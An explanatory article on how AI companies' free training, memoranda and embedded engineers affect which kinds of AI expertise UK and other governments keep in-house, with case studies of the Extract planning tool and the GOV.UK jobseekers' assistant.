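# When frontier AI vendors train civil servants, who ends up holding the expertise

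## What do AI companies offer governments, and which kinds of expertise are at stake?

Frontier AI vendors are the companies that sell access to the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft as a reseller. Since 2025 they have also taught civil servants to use AI, signed partnership agreements with ministries and lent governments their own engineers, often free or at a steep discount. How much officials can do for themselves afterwards matters because a government that relies on its supplier's knowledge will struggle to replace that supplier or check its work.

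The United Kingdom's agreement with Google Cloud, the arm of Google that rents out computing power and AI models, is among the best documented of these arrangements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced it on 9 July 2025. According to DSIT's press release *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* (2025), Google Cloud would "aim" to train "up to" 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030, wording that would let Google train only a few thousand and still meet its commitment. DSIT also expects Google Cloud to help public bodies move off ageing computer systems, and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, to support the government's technical staff in adopting new tools. The two sides will look into a single platform for monitoring cyberattacks across government.

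No money changes hands under the UK government's partnership with Google. When The Stack, a technology news site, asked the government what it had signed, a spokesperson replied that the partnership contains no specific commercial agreement and "sits outside of the Procurement Act", the 2023 law on how UK public bodies buy. Any contract that follows will have to comply with the Act. The spokesperson said that government gets help with old technology, training for its staff and some of DeepMind's expertise, while Google, as a strategic partner, gets "a visible position in the public sector market". Some campaigners also accused ministers of handing public data to an American company, but The Stack looked more closely and thought the charge unfounded. Departments remain legally responsible for the personal data they hold, according to a minister's answer to the House of Lords reproduced in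 Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

Google has much to gain from visibility because it started so far behind. The Stack counted £1 million of work for Google Cloud and £365 million for Amazon Web Services under G-Cloud 13, one edition of the catalogue from which UK public bodies buy cloud services. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs deal with Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants* cites figures from the data firm Tussell that put Google Cloud's UK contracts at £11.1 million or more since it announced a public sector division in 2023. Two months after the July agreement, the government announced a £400 million Google Cloud deal for sharing classified information, in *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* (2025). Computer Weekly understood it to be the first government deal that Google Cloud had made public since the partnership. Officials had probably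 been negotiating a defence contract of that size since well before July, so the deal is weak evidence that free training wins business.

The training offer was limited at first. Google promised to tailor material on Skills Boost, its existing free online learning platform, and told The Stack that it had no agreement to hold sessions in person. DSIT said participation would be voluntary. Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025) records DSIT's answer of 1 August that it had not yet agreed with Google how to deliver the courses, though it expected the company to follow the government's AI Playbook. In December another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, still described the partnership as "at an early stage", according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025).

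### The forms of help, and who pays

Free courses like Google's cost the vendor little, since most of the lessons already exist. Who pays for other kinds of help varies.

American agencies tend to get training together with a licence. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a 27-month agreement, announced on 10 September 2026, with the General Services Administration, the US federal government's central purchasing agency. OpenAI waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and charges half the standard price for usage. It also provides onboarding, webinars and an expanded Government Academy for public servants. State, local and tribal bodies can have the same terms, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million people. California made a statewide agreement on 4 December, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*.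 Because taxpayers still pay for usage, a course that turns an occasional user into a daily one increases the agency's bill.

Vendors also pay other organisations to train and support users. In November 2026 Google's US public sector business set aside $45 million for partner firms that help government and education customers deploy and adopt Gemini, its family of AI models, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google Public Sector unveils GBP-style Gemini partner push*. The package includes training and a partner-led programme to help users get started. Vendor-neutral training is not run by a seller or centred on one seller's product. The Gemini training does not meet that definition, even if the trainer works for a consultancy, because Google funds it and it centres on Google's product.

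According to the law firm CMS, Meta gave $1 million to a programme that brings British AI experts into government through the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The experts build open-source tools, for instance to help councils decide which roads to repair first, and government keeps full ownership of what they make. Departments can run, inspect and adapt the models in house. The programme involves fewer people than a training course, but much deeper knowledge.

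An embedded engineer works inside a public body's team while an AI company still pays or employs them. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) describes Google DeepMind staff working with officials, Google Cloud, the British AI firm Faculty and planners from Barnet, Camden and Dorset on a tool to help decide householders' planning applications. Trials began in May 2026, and the taxpayer is paying through an £8.2 million contract. Anthropic agreed in January 2026 to have its engineers work beside civil servants on an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Other company staff take leave to work for government, which pays them while they serve. The US Tech Force, which the federal government launched in December 2025, takes in some managers from technology companies this way.

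### What a memorandum commits anyone to

Many of these relationships start with a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of intent that usually has no legal force. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed one on 21 July 2025, less than two weeks after the Google announcement.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses "will" for general undertakings and "may" for anything more specific. The two sides will look for ways to deploy advanced models in government and the private sector, and OpenAI will work with DSIT to find possible routes to the infrastructure that the government wants. Both will also collaborate to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI and to mitigate those risks, which is the only undertaking that goes beyond looking for opportunities. The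 activities listed under "may" are AI skills workshops, projects across departments in justice, defence and education technology, a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones (areas the government has picked for AI data centres), and a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves future procurement decisions open. It includes no sums of money, deadlines or number of officials to train, and it does not specify who would own or maintain a tool that the two sides built together.

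*No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (UKTN, 2026) reports that, eight months after the signing, DSIT had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum. DSIT said this in reply to a freedom of information request from Valliance, a consultancy that advises businesses on AI and has an interest in the government moving faster. The government was already using OpenAI's models, however. On the day of the signing, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that they ran inside a GOV.UK chatbot for small businesses and several of the tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant. Officials had built those tools on OpenAI's ordinary developer service, which doesn't require a memorandum.

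A later UK memorandum with Google DeepMind offers more, including priority access to AI tools for British scientists and help preparing data for research fields such as fusion energy, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Google*. DeepMind announced an automated laboratory at the same time, but officials will get little practice there because the company funds it entirely and the government has no part in running it.

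Other countries have made different kinds of agreements. Computer Weekly's *Philippine government taps Google Cloud to deploy AI agents* (2026) reports that the Philippine government turned to Google Cloud in June 2026 for AI tools for its public servants. The same announcement included a cyber defence alliance across agencies and an upgrade to subsea network infrastructure. Combining so much in one programme makes it harder for a government to change suppliers for part of it later. Rwanda's February 2026 memorandum with Anthropic includes model access, training and usage credits for the government's software developers, so it is aimed at the people who build systems. Estonia began with schoolchildren. In February 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply the country's secondary schools with ChatGPT Edu, a version for education.

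### Why each side signs

British ministers complain mainly about the suppliers they already have. In *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, Kyle (2025) said that more than one in four public sector systems run on outdated technology, rising to 70% in some police forces and NHS trusts. He said some suppliers had kept customers' data on archaic servers and raised maintenance prices year after year. He was describing lock-in, where a customer would prefer another supplier but finds leaving too costly. The switching cost is everything the customer would have to spend or lose by leaving, including any exit fee, retraining staff and rebuilding work that depends on the old product.

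Kyle also complained that hundreds of councils, hospital trusts and police forces negotiate alone, without the experience or market power to get a good price, and that some end up with technology that does not work for them. Economists call the underlying problem information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows much more about the product than the buyer can find out. By Kyle's figures, the public sector spends £21 billion a year on technology. He wanted government to bargain as a single client and to have many more people who understand what it is buying. The target is for one in ten civil servants to work in digital and technology roles by 2030, and free training from Google is a cheap way to meet part of it.

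UK public bodies depend heavily on a few large technology companies. Some 95% of them spent money in 2023/24 on hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Of £17.7 billion spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers. A House of Commons committee has called such reliance an "unacceptable point of weakness", as quoted in Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026). Baroness Lloyd acknowledged the dependence on the government's behalf in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Service Providers* (2025), and pointed to a new procurement centre and an online marketplace to bring in smaller suppliers. She argues that the partnership with Google, itself a hyperscaler, adds competition. The cloud contracts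 support her, since Google has £1 million of work against Amazon's £365 million. It is less clear that she is right about AI, where Google is a leader and officials who learned on its products may be inclined to buy them.

The companies are open about wanting customers. In return for good prices, Kyle offered them "access to the biggest client in the country", and OpenAI counts the UK among its three largest markets for paid subscribers and developers. They also want influence. Larter and Thacker, writing for Google DeepMind, hope that the British planning tools will serve as a model for other governments. OpenAI says it offers its American discount because public servants should help shape how government uses AI, and need good tools and strong safeguards to do so. It also says it does not train its models on the data of business and government customers, and it offers verified government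 bodies special access to a model for cyber defence.

Vendors can be sincere about safety while also seeking sales, because an agency that makes the news for using a model carelessly harms both the public and the vendor's reputation. The two motives diverge only over certain kinds of knowledge, since a vendor gains much more when officials learn to use its product well than when they learn how to replace it.

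### One planning office, four kinds of expertise

Four kinds of expertise are at stake when a public body adopts AI: using a tool, building and running a system, buying well, and judging whether a system works and is safe. The term "AI skills" is too loose to show who holds each kind. A planning office that adopts a document-reading tool needs all four, though not necessarily from its own staff.

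In England, a tool called Extract helps councils digitise their planning records. Decades of these records exist as scans and paper maps, including conservation area boundaries, tree protection orders, and Article 4 Directions, which remove a property owner's usual right to make certain changes without planning permission. An officer takes between 15 minutes and two hours to digitise one document, while Extract produces a draft in about two minutes. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team of AI specialists, built Extract with the housing ministry, MHCLG, and every planning authority in England has had free access to it since June 2026.

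Extract is easy to operate. An officer logs in with a government email address, uploads a scan, checks the draft against the original and downloads the result. According to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026), the ministry provides an introductory video and an online drop-in session every two weeks, and by mid-June 50 authorities were using the tool and had processed over 1,000 documents.

Repairing Extract takes people who know how it turns an uploaded document into a draft. MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025) explains the steps. A large language model, Google's Gemini, reads the document and fills in a fixed form with dates, places and decisions. Other software, including an image model from Meta, traces the boundary drawn on the map. The system then matches features on the old map to a modern one, such as road junctions and the corners of buildings, and uses them to stretch and rotate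 the shape into its true position. The team had planned eight weeks for the experiment and needed another four, mostly for the maps. If a conservation area appears in the wrong street, only i.AI and the ministry's team can work out which step went wrong. Councils cannot, and they do not need to while that team exists. The ministry has also prepared to run the service on its own systems, as it reported in MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2026).

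Nobody in government can repair Gemini itself. If Google changed or withdrew the model, the team would have to adapt its software to another one. It would have a head start because it built a set of old planning documents paired with the correct modern data, and it can run any new model on those documents and count the mistakes. A council that bought a finished product from a vendor would not have such a test set unless it had asked for one.

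Councils have no price to negotiate for Extract, although the computing cost about 10p a document in the 2025 trial. Officials needed more buying skill for the newer tool, which is for deciding householders' applications. It cost £8.2 million including VAT, according to the government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). DSIT's award notice, *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026), shows that Google Cloud won against four other bidders. Each bidder had to spend two unpaid weeks building a working prototype, which officials then judged at a demonstration day. The aim is to cut processing from eight weeks or more to about four, but the notice excludes from that target whatever software cannot speed up, such as the 21-day statutory consultation, site visits and committee dates. Writing that exclusion took knowledge of planning procedure and of what a vendor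 might promise. DSIT ran the competition on the housing ministry's behalf, so that knowledge is in Whitehall and not in the councils that will use the tool. Officials will need it again by May 2028, when the contract ends unless they extend it for a year.

Recognising when the tool is wrong is the hardest of the four kinds of expertise, and the one for which a vendor's assurances are least useful. i.AI tested Extract on 413 documents for which it already had records made by hand. *Extract evaluation* (2026) estimates that officers will need to make only minor edits in 59% to 72% of cases, and concludes that the tool is not fit to run without a person checking it. Results for the same document can also vary between runs. Over three runs, the tool produced at least one good result for three quarters of the documents, but an officer who runs it once has a lower chance of getting one. Some apparent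 errors were not errors. Extract sometimes listed trees that were missing from the council's record because the tree had been felled or that part of the order had been removed. A planner who knows the area might spot this, but to anyone else it would look as if the AI had made up a tree.

Interpreting test results is a separate skill. In the 2025 trial, 90% of the boundaries the AI traced closely matched those people had drawn, and the team called the results remarkably accurate. A year later, on the larger and more representative set, i.AI expected only 40% to 58% of Article 4 areas to pass. MHCLG reports that the tool had improved a good deal in between, but the test had changed. The trial had scored shape and position separately, whereas the later test required a traced area to overlap the true one by at least 80% on the modern map, so a perfect outline in the wrong place would fail. Article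 4 documents are also often old, and many of their maps show open land with few landmarks. An official who knew only the 90% figure, and did not know to ask what it measured, might approve a boundary that wrongly tells a homeowner she needs no permission.

Andrew Powell, who coordinates the local plan at Stoke-on-Trent City Council, reported that the data he had asked Extract for was 100% accurate, though he noted that his sample was small. i.AI used a tree order from Stoke as its example of a complete failure to place a map. The map showed a bowling club but no road names.

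## What do officials learn from company-run courses?

Civil servants who take up Google's training mostly learn to work with Google's own products. In July 2025, Google offered them lessons on Skills Boost. It has since opened a larger training site, Google Skills, where learners earn badges, keep up streaks and practise coding with Gemini Code Assist, its programming assistant. Google reports 26 million course completions in a year across all learners. Neither the company nor DSIT appears to have published how many of those learners are British officials, so outsiders cannot tell how close Google is to training 100,000 officials.

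Google Cloud built a training page for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. The page lists 18 modules, and every title starts with "Google Cloud". They run from the basics of the company's cloud console to writing software with Gemini. The four on machine learning take up seven days of scientists' time, even if the lessons are free. Google Cloud writes on the page that its partnership helps Dstl develop expertise in areas "like AI safety, data management, and building robust AI systems", yet no module title mentions safety. The page also advertises Google's £400 million defence contract.

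### Three syllabuses, sorted by what they teach

Government also sends technical staff to many vendors' courses at once. In 2023 the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which then led on technology across Whitehall, urged civil servants to earn a certificate from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle (CDDO, *Get Cloud Certified this October*, 2023). The Government Digital Service (GDS) now runs a bigger campaign every autumn. It offered public servants over 200 free ways to learn or earn a certificate in 2025 (GDS, *Ready to grow your digital skills?*, 2025) and over 250 in 2026 (GDS, *Get Tech Certified*, 2026). techUK, the industry's trade association, lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies that took part in 2025.

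A shorter list, Government Digital and Data's *Technical Curriculum*, contains 19 free AI courses for public servants with a technical interest. Twelve have a company or its product in the title. A company may still have written the other seven.

Apolitical, an online learning platform for public servants, runs the Government AI Campus with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) describes four free courses: an introduction to AI in government, a course for leaders, a longer one on how AI works and how to manage its risks, and one on health care.

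Titles and short descriptions are enough to sort these modules by the main kind of expertise each one teaches. Modules on operating finished software count as using a tool, and modules on designing, coding, training or administering a system count as building and running. Those on specifying, comparing or contracting for a product count as buying well, and those on testing, limits and risks count as judging. A module that covers two kinds goes under the scarcer one, which favours the syllabus.

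| Syllabus | Using a tool | Building and running | Buying well | Judging | None of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital and Data, 19 courses | 1 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Google Cloud for Dstl, 18 modules | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apolitical, 4 courses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Another reader might put several modules in different columns, because titles give little detail about individual lessons. A course on designing an Azure system, for example, may well include an hour on testing it. But none of the 41 seems to be mainly about buying. The only course in the government list classed as judging teaches staff to customise and evaluate language models on Amazon's SageMaker service. Google Cloud describes the content of the "data model governance" module in Dstl's list as model maintenance, although the title suggests oversight.

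Many of the courses teach officials to build AI systems, which complicates the complaint that vendors only train users. Somebody who completed the advanced courses in the government list would know how to put an AI agent into service, a scarce skill in any department. Some modules would remain more useful than others after a change of supplier. The principles of machine learning apply everywhere, but three of Dstl's 18 modules teach LookML, the language for describing data in Google's Looker reporting software. LookML is of little use to an analyst whose department moves to another product.

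Apolitical's three courses on judging AI are introductory. They cover what AI can and cannot do, the main risks and the relevant rules, but none would prepare an official to design a test like the one i.AI ran on Extract. In July 2025 Apolitical was planning a course on AI and procurement, which would be the first course on buying in any of these lists.

Officials who are not technical specialists also learn from vendors. The government's *A to Z of the best free courses for civil servants* recommends a set of modules on AI ethics, "each developed by industry leaders". The government's own general curriculum includes training in Microsoft products such as Excel and the AI assistant Copilot, according to *Digital and data learning*. Google Cloud offers government staff a Generative AI Leader exam aimed at managers. It tests the fundamentals of the technology, business strategy and Google Cloud's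 own AI products, so managers who pass will know one vendor's products well when they have to choose between several.

### AI Skills Boost and its million completions

AI Skills Boost, Britain's largest programme of company-run AI courses, is for workers in general, but Computer Weekly reported that the government also promotes it to NHS and council staff. The programme began in June 2025 and aims to teach AI skills to 10 million people by 2030. Its courses are on a government website, the AI Skills Hub, alongside several hundred others.

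Skills England, the government's skills agency, assessed 14 of the courses against a benchmark and awards a digital badge to people who finish them. Smith, who chairs the agency, writes in *AI Skills Boost* (2026) that the benchmark measures whether a learner can use simple AI tools confidently and responsibly. A course can therefore pass by teaching people to use a tool and to exercise some judgement about when to trust it. The free beginner courses on the site include Amazon's Introduction to Generative AI and Gemini for Google Workspace, which covers the AI features in Google's office software.

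The programme's headline figure is 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026. According to DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), eleven companies supplied the data, counting courses taken by their own employees as well as customers, at every level from basic AI literacy to machine learning engineering. Anyone who took three courses could be counted three times. DSIT will not publish a breakdown by company or course because of commercial sensitivity, so the number of public servants in the total is unknown.

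The website had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April 2026, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That is far fewer than the million completions, but the two figures are compatible because most of the completions came before the expanded site opened in January and the companies also teach on their own platforms.

An earlier scheme shows why the definition of a completed course matters. In 2020 the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on a "skills toolkit", a website that directed people to free digital and numeracy courses. Patel (2026) recalls in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* that the department counted web hits as registrations and some three-minute visits as completed courses. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the department paused publication of the data, and the platform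 closed after two years. Nobody has shown that the AI Skills Boost companies count this loosely, but outsiders can't rule it out without a breakdown of their figures.

### InnovateUS and the Government AI Campus

InnovateUS, an American non-profit with no AI product to sell, teaches public servants. It has trained more than 250,000 people across all 50 states and Washington, DC, though not all of them studied AI. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, the October 2026 post introducing the first report from InnovateUS's Observatory of Public Sector AI, includes courses and workshops in human-centred design and data analysis in that total.

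*51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) draws on 106,300 surveys taken before a course and 67,002 taken afterwards, between June 2024 and May 2026. It reports that 51% of respondents had never used generative AI and another 14% had tried it only outside work. Among non-users, 28% thought it did not apply to their job, 23% did not know how to use it, and 19% were unsure whether their employer allowed it. *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026) reports that participants who knew little about AI could think of few uses beyond writing reports and summarising files.

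After a course, learners felt more able to picture practical uses for AI, and beginners gained most. These results probably overstate the benefit somewhat. There were 37% fewer surveys after the courses than before, and if the people who dropped out were the least impressed, the remaining answers would look better. The sample is also voluntary. Perhaps the most useful finding for an agency is that 19% did not know whether they were allowed to use AI, because a manager can settle that question without a course.

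Apolitical's Government AI Campus works on a similar model but across many countries. It opened in July 2023 with the aim of preparing a million public servants for AI. Two years later Apolitical reported reaching 100,000, though according to a footnote that number includes every visitor who used the Campus's tools and content. More than 62,000 people had enrolled in a course. They rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.6 out of 10.

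The Campus would count as vendor-neutral training, despite Google.org's money. Apolitical sells no AI model, and its course descriptions don't centre on any company's product. It worked with academics and institutions such as Stanford Online and the SDA Bocconi business school in Milan. But the courses are hardly neutral about whether governments should adopt AI. Apolitical writes that governments that are not "AI-ready" will miss a generational opportunity for prosperity. An official who thinks a particular service should do without AI will find less help there.

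Meera Alshamsi, a data specialist in the government of the United Arab Emirates, said the introductory course taught her to start with the problem and then decide which AI tool fits. She thought most people go straight to the newest tool. Her lesson is relevant to buying AI as well as using it.

Apolitical's surveys give a very different picture of officials from InnovateUS's. In a July 2025 poll of 304 members of its online community, 82% used generative AI at work, 51% had received guidance on it and only 25% had received training. People who answer an AI learning platform's poll are presumably keener on AI than their colleagues, so the InnovateUS sample is the better guide to ordinary public workers, at least in the US. The Apolitical poll is more useful for showing that, even among enthusiasts, most of those using AI had received no training.

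### Attendance, confidence and skill

Nearly all the evidence on what officials learn from company-run courses concerns attendance or learners' opinions. Microsoft promotes its certificates to UK public servants with figures from a 2023 report by Pearson VUE, a company that runs certification exams. In that report, 92% of certified people said they were more confident and 79% said colleagues respected them more. Confidence does not make up for a lack of skill when a tool makes plausible mistakes, because a more confident user may check its output less.

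Vendor certificates at least involve an exam, which puts the vendors ahead of InnovateUS and Apolitical on that point. Passing Microsoft's exam for designing AI systems on Azure is better evidence of learning than rating a course 8.6 out of 10. But exams reach fewer people than videos. Gomm (2025), who works for the business software company ServiceNow, announced 300 free exam vouchers for the whole UK public sector in that year's GDS campaign. A vendor's exam also tests whether candidates can operate that vendor's product, so they may pass without knowing whether a rival's product would suit their department better.

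There is even less evidence about whether training changes officials' work. When Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT responsibly, they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it, according to Reboot Democracy. That is better evidence than a satisfaction score, but the employees estimated the time themselves, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having ChatGPT. InnovateUS has said its Observatory should next study everyday work and services for residents. Apolitical cites large trials in the UK and Australia in which training was associated with confidence, but that doesn't show whether the work improved.

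In Britain, the free courses may go unevaluated because they are free. In an earlier answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that government monitors and evaluates the AI courses it funds, and listed conversion degrees, apprenticeships and bootcamps. He said that industry partners deliver AI Skills Boost at no cost, and that government "continues to track delivery", which means completions.

None of these evaluations compares company-run training with vendor-neutral training. A fair comparison would randomly assign officials to one or the other and, some weeks later, give both groups the same work on a product neither course covered, with a few errors planted for them to catch. Until someone runs such a trial, the content of the courses is better evidence of the difference than any of the scores.

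### The dispute over company teaching

British critics see AI Skills Boost as state-endorsed marketing. In *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'*, Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) object that all 14 badged courses come from big American organisations and train people on their own platforms. They think AI literacy should also cover people's rights, how to negotiate over the use of AI at work, and whether to use it for a given task at all. They quote a Google slide that emerged in American court proceedings, on the value of getting its software into schools: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." The slide is weak evidence about mid-career officials, because it was about children and officials rarely choose their own software, but it is stronger evidence of how Google has thought about teaching.

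The other half of the complaint is that companies crowd out local teachers. *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, a Computer Weekly article that Carmi and Duarte also co-wrote, puts the cost of the AI Skills Hub at £4.1 million. It calls for an investigation into why the consultancy PwC won the contract when established British skills providers had also bid. This doesn't prove that local groups lost learners, and several of the article's authors run or work with such groups.

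Prices on the website make their worry plausible, though. Patel found 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all but four of them free. Around 60% of the more than 590 courses in the whole catalogue charged a fee, so roughly three quarters of the courses from other providers did. Some of the paid courses are full master's degrees, which normally charge fees. Even so, the three companies wrote most of the free courses, the only ones a council officer with no training budget can afford.

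Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the companies teach for free, and a department that sends staff on their courses may save money elsewhere. Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI skills* justifies the certificates as a way to build in-house capability and reduce reliance on contractors. That argument is fair but limited. An official who can run an Azure system does work for which the department might otherwise pay a consultancy, and the state keeps more of the skill of building and running systems, but the department still depends on Azure.

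The number of people reached is a less convincing argument for company-run courses. The million completions of AI Skills Boost courses include those taken through One Big Thing, the civil service's own annual learning campaign, which was about AI in 2025. InnovateUS, which has no product to promote, has taught a quarter of a million public workers. How many officials take a course may depend more on their employer's instructions than on who teaches it. Google's courses for British officials are voluntary, but the United Arab Emirates made Apolitical's introductory course compulsory for more than 54,000 federal staff, and just over half of those enrolled had finished it within two months.

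The best argument for vendor-run courses is that vendors know their own tools. Amazon's engineers will explain Amazon's agent software better than a civil service college could, and will update the lesson when the product changes. But knowing the tool does not help much with the official's side of the work. Reboot Democracy describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and failed to notice that the chatbot's text played down signs of danger. A vendor's course might have prevented the first mistake, but catching the second required knowledge of child protection, which OpenAI is in no position to teach.

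## What stays behind when company engineers work inside government?

Officials who build a system alongside a company's engineers can learn things that no course covers, because they watch experienced people deal with real failures. They can also end up with a system that works well but that no government employee understands. The outcome depends mostly on what the engineers leave behind and whether the officials who worked with them stay in their jobs.

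### How knowledge passes between two teams

Code is the easiest thing to hand over. If both teams work in a shared repository, officials can see who changed what, and they learn most by reviewing the company's changes and writing some themselves. Under a deadline, the company's engineers tend to write nearly everything because they are faster, and officials approve changes they only half understand. The code may also depend on services that only the company runs, in which case the government's program will stop working when the company leaves.

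Documentation should record why the team built the system as it did, including what it tried and dropped. Suppose an engineer finds that a benefits assistant makes up rules when given more than five pages of guidance at once, so she sets a five-page limit. If she doesn't record the reason, an official may later lift the limit to get fuller answers and bring the invented rules back. Teams usually write this documentation last, when the people who know the reasons are about to start another project.

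A test set like the one i.AI built for Extract may be the most useful thing a company can leave behind, since officials can use it to check a repair or a new model without asking anyone. It doesn't help them if the company keeps it, and it becomes outdated if nobody updates it, since the correct answer to a question about the minimum wage, for example, changes every April.

Officials also have to learn the operating routines, including who watches the system, what counts as a serious fault, and how to restore the previous version. They learn these by taking their turn on call. If the company's engineers handle every serious fault themselves, the public team is left with procedures it has never carried out.

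Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. An engineer might read three bad answers from a chatbot and suspect, before checking anything, that the software fetched the wrong page of guidance, yet be unable to write down how she knew. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none succeeded from written instructions alone, and that those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

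People pass on tacit knowledge only by working together, and this takes months. Officials can share a room with the company's engineers and still not learn it if the engineers work on the AI while the officials work on the web pages. The knowledge also stays with individuals, so an agency has to start again if it staffs its half of the project with contractors or moves its officials to other jobs after a year.

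### The GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers

In the UK's most prominent experiment with embedded engineers, Anthropic is using its Claude models to build an assistant with the Government Digital Service (GDS). The assistant will help people find work and training and direct them to the right public service. It can take steps on a person's behalf as well as answer questions, and it remembers earlier conversations if the user lets it. Anthropic says a central goal is to build AI expertise within government. Its engineers will work beside civil servants throughout, so that government "can independently maintain the system".

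Anthropic appears to be doing this for free. DSIT's August 2025 tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion*, gives a contract value of £0 and dates of 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. In March 2026 DSIT's public record of the procurement still contained no award notice, so the link to Anthropic rests on the close match between the descriptions of the tender and Anthropic's project, including the first group of users.

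techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) describes a 12-month pro-bono pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment" and acknowledges that working unpaid limits participation. An earlier notice, DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), invited companies with their own large language models and told consultancies and integration firms that the opportunity was not relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. DSIT wanted to learn what the newest agents could do from the people who make them, but the restriction left out the firms with the most practice at fitting one supplier's model into another organisation's systems and then leaving.

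Paid work for other suppliers was due to follow. techUK's list of likely contracts includes integration, data engineering, and "evaluation and testing frameworks". An outside tester would be independent of Anthropic, but if it both designed and ran the tests, the skill of judging the assistant would sit with a contractor, and GDS would have to pay for it again with every new version. DSIT has already contracted out some of the engineering. It paid Mthree Corporate Consulting £99,000 for cloud engineering on "GOV.UK Agents" between late January and the end of March 2026 (DSIT, 2026).

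Ministers have said little about progress. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, wrote on 16 March 2026 that the pilot would be "concluding soon" and that GDS would then evaluate it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He promised that the final report would consider accuracy and value to citizens. He did not say whether GDS could run the assistant without Anthropic, though the question had not asked about that. Two days later Narayan answered a question about whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to specific, measurable deliverables under their memoranda. He pointed to the published texts and gave the assistant as an example of work under way.

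The timetable has also slipped. In March 2025 DSIT intended to extend the service to all users in 2026/27. By August, the earliest date for a national rollout was the end of 2027, according to DSIT's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (2025). The delay may help GDS's own staff, who would have longer to learn the system before millions of people depend on it.

### What GDS could maintain alone

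The Government Digital Service (GDS) is better placed than most public bodies to take over a system like the jobseekers' assistant, because its own staff built GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's published guidance. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. That experience gives a fair idea of which parts of the jobseekers' assistant GDS could look after.

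The interface is the simplest part for GDS to look after. GDS already runs the GOV.UK app, and put Chat into a test version for 641 people. It could also look after the connections to other public bodies' data, such as job listings and training courses, if those bodies warn it before changing their systems. The assistant's memory needs more care. If GDS keeps records of what users have told the assistant in its own database, another model could read them. If it relies on the vendor's memory feature, it would have to extract and convert the records before changing supplier.

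GDS knows how to test answers. Subject experts and automated tools scored Chat's replies, and assessors marked a reply as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Accuracy rose from 76% at the first benchmark to 90%, partly because of work by GDS's data scientists and partly because the underlying models improved. Only part of that method will work for the new assistant. Assessors can judge an answer about childcare from its text, but an agent that helps someone back into work over six weeks may give good advice every time and still send her to a course she can't afford. To catch that, GDS would need test cases that follow a person's whole situation, which take much longer to write and mark.

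The GDS team probably also understands Chat's safeguards against misuse well enough to repair them. During the pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick Chat into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and all of them failed. GDS worked out that it would have to redesign some of those safeguards if it wanted to show users the start of an answer before the rest was ready.

GDS could not maintain Claude, the model the whole assistant runs on, just as i.AI could not repair Gemini. This already affects Chat, which reaches Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, longer than GDS would like, partly because the newest models were slower than the versions before them. GDS could look for ways around the delay, but it could not make the model faster.

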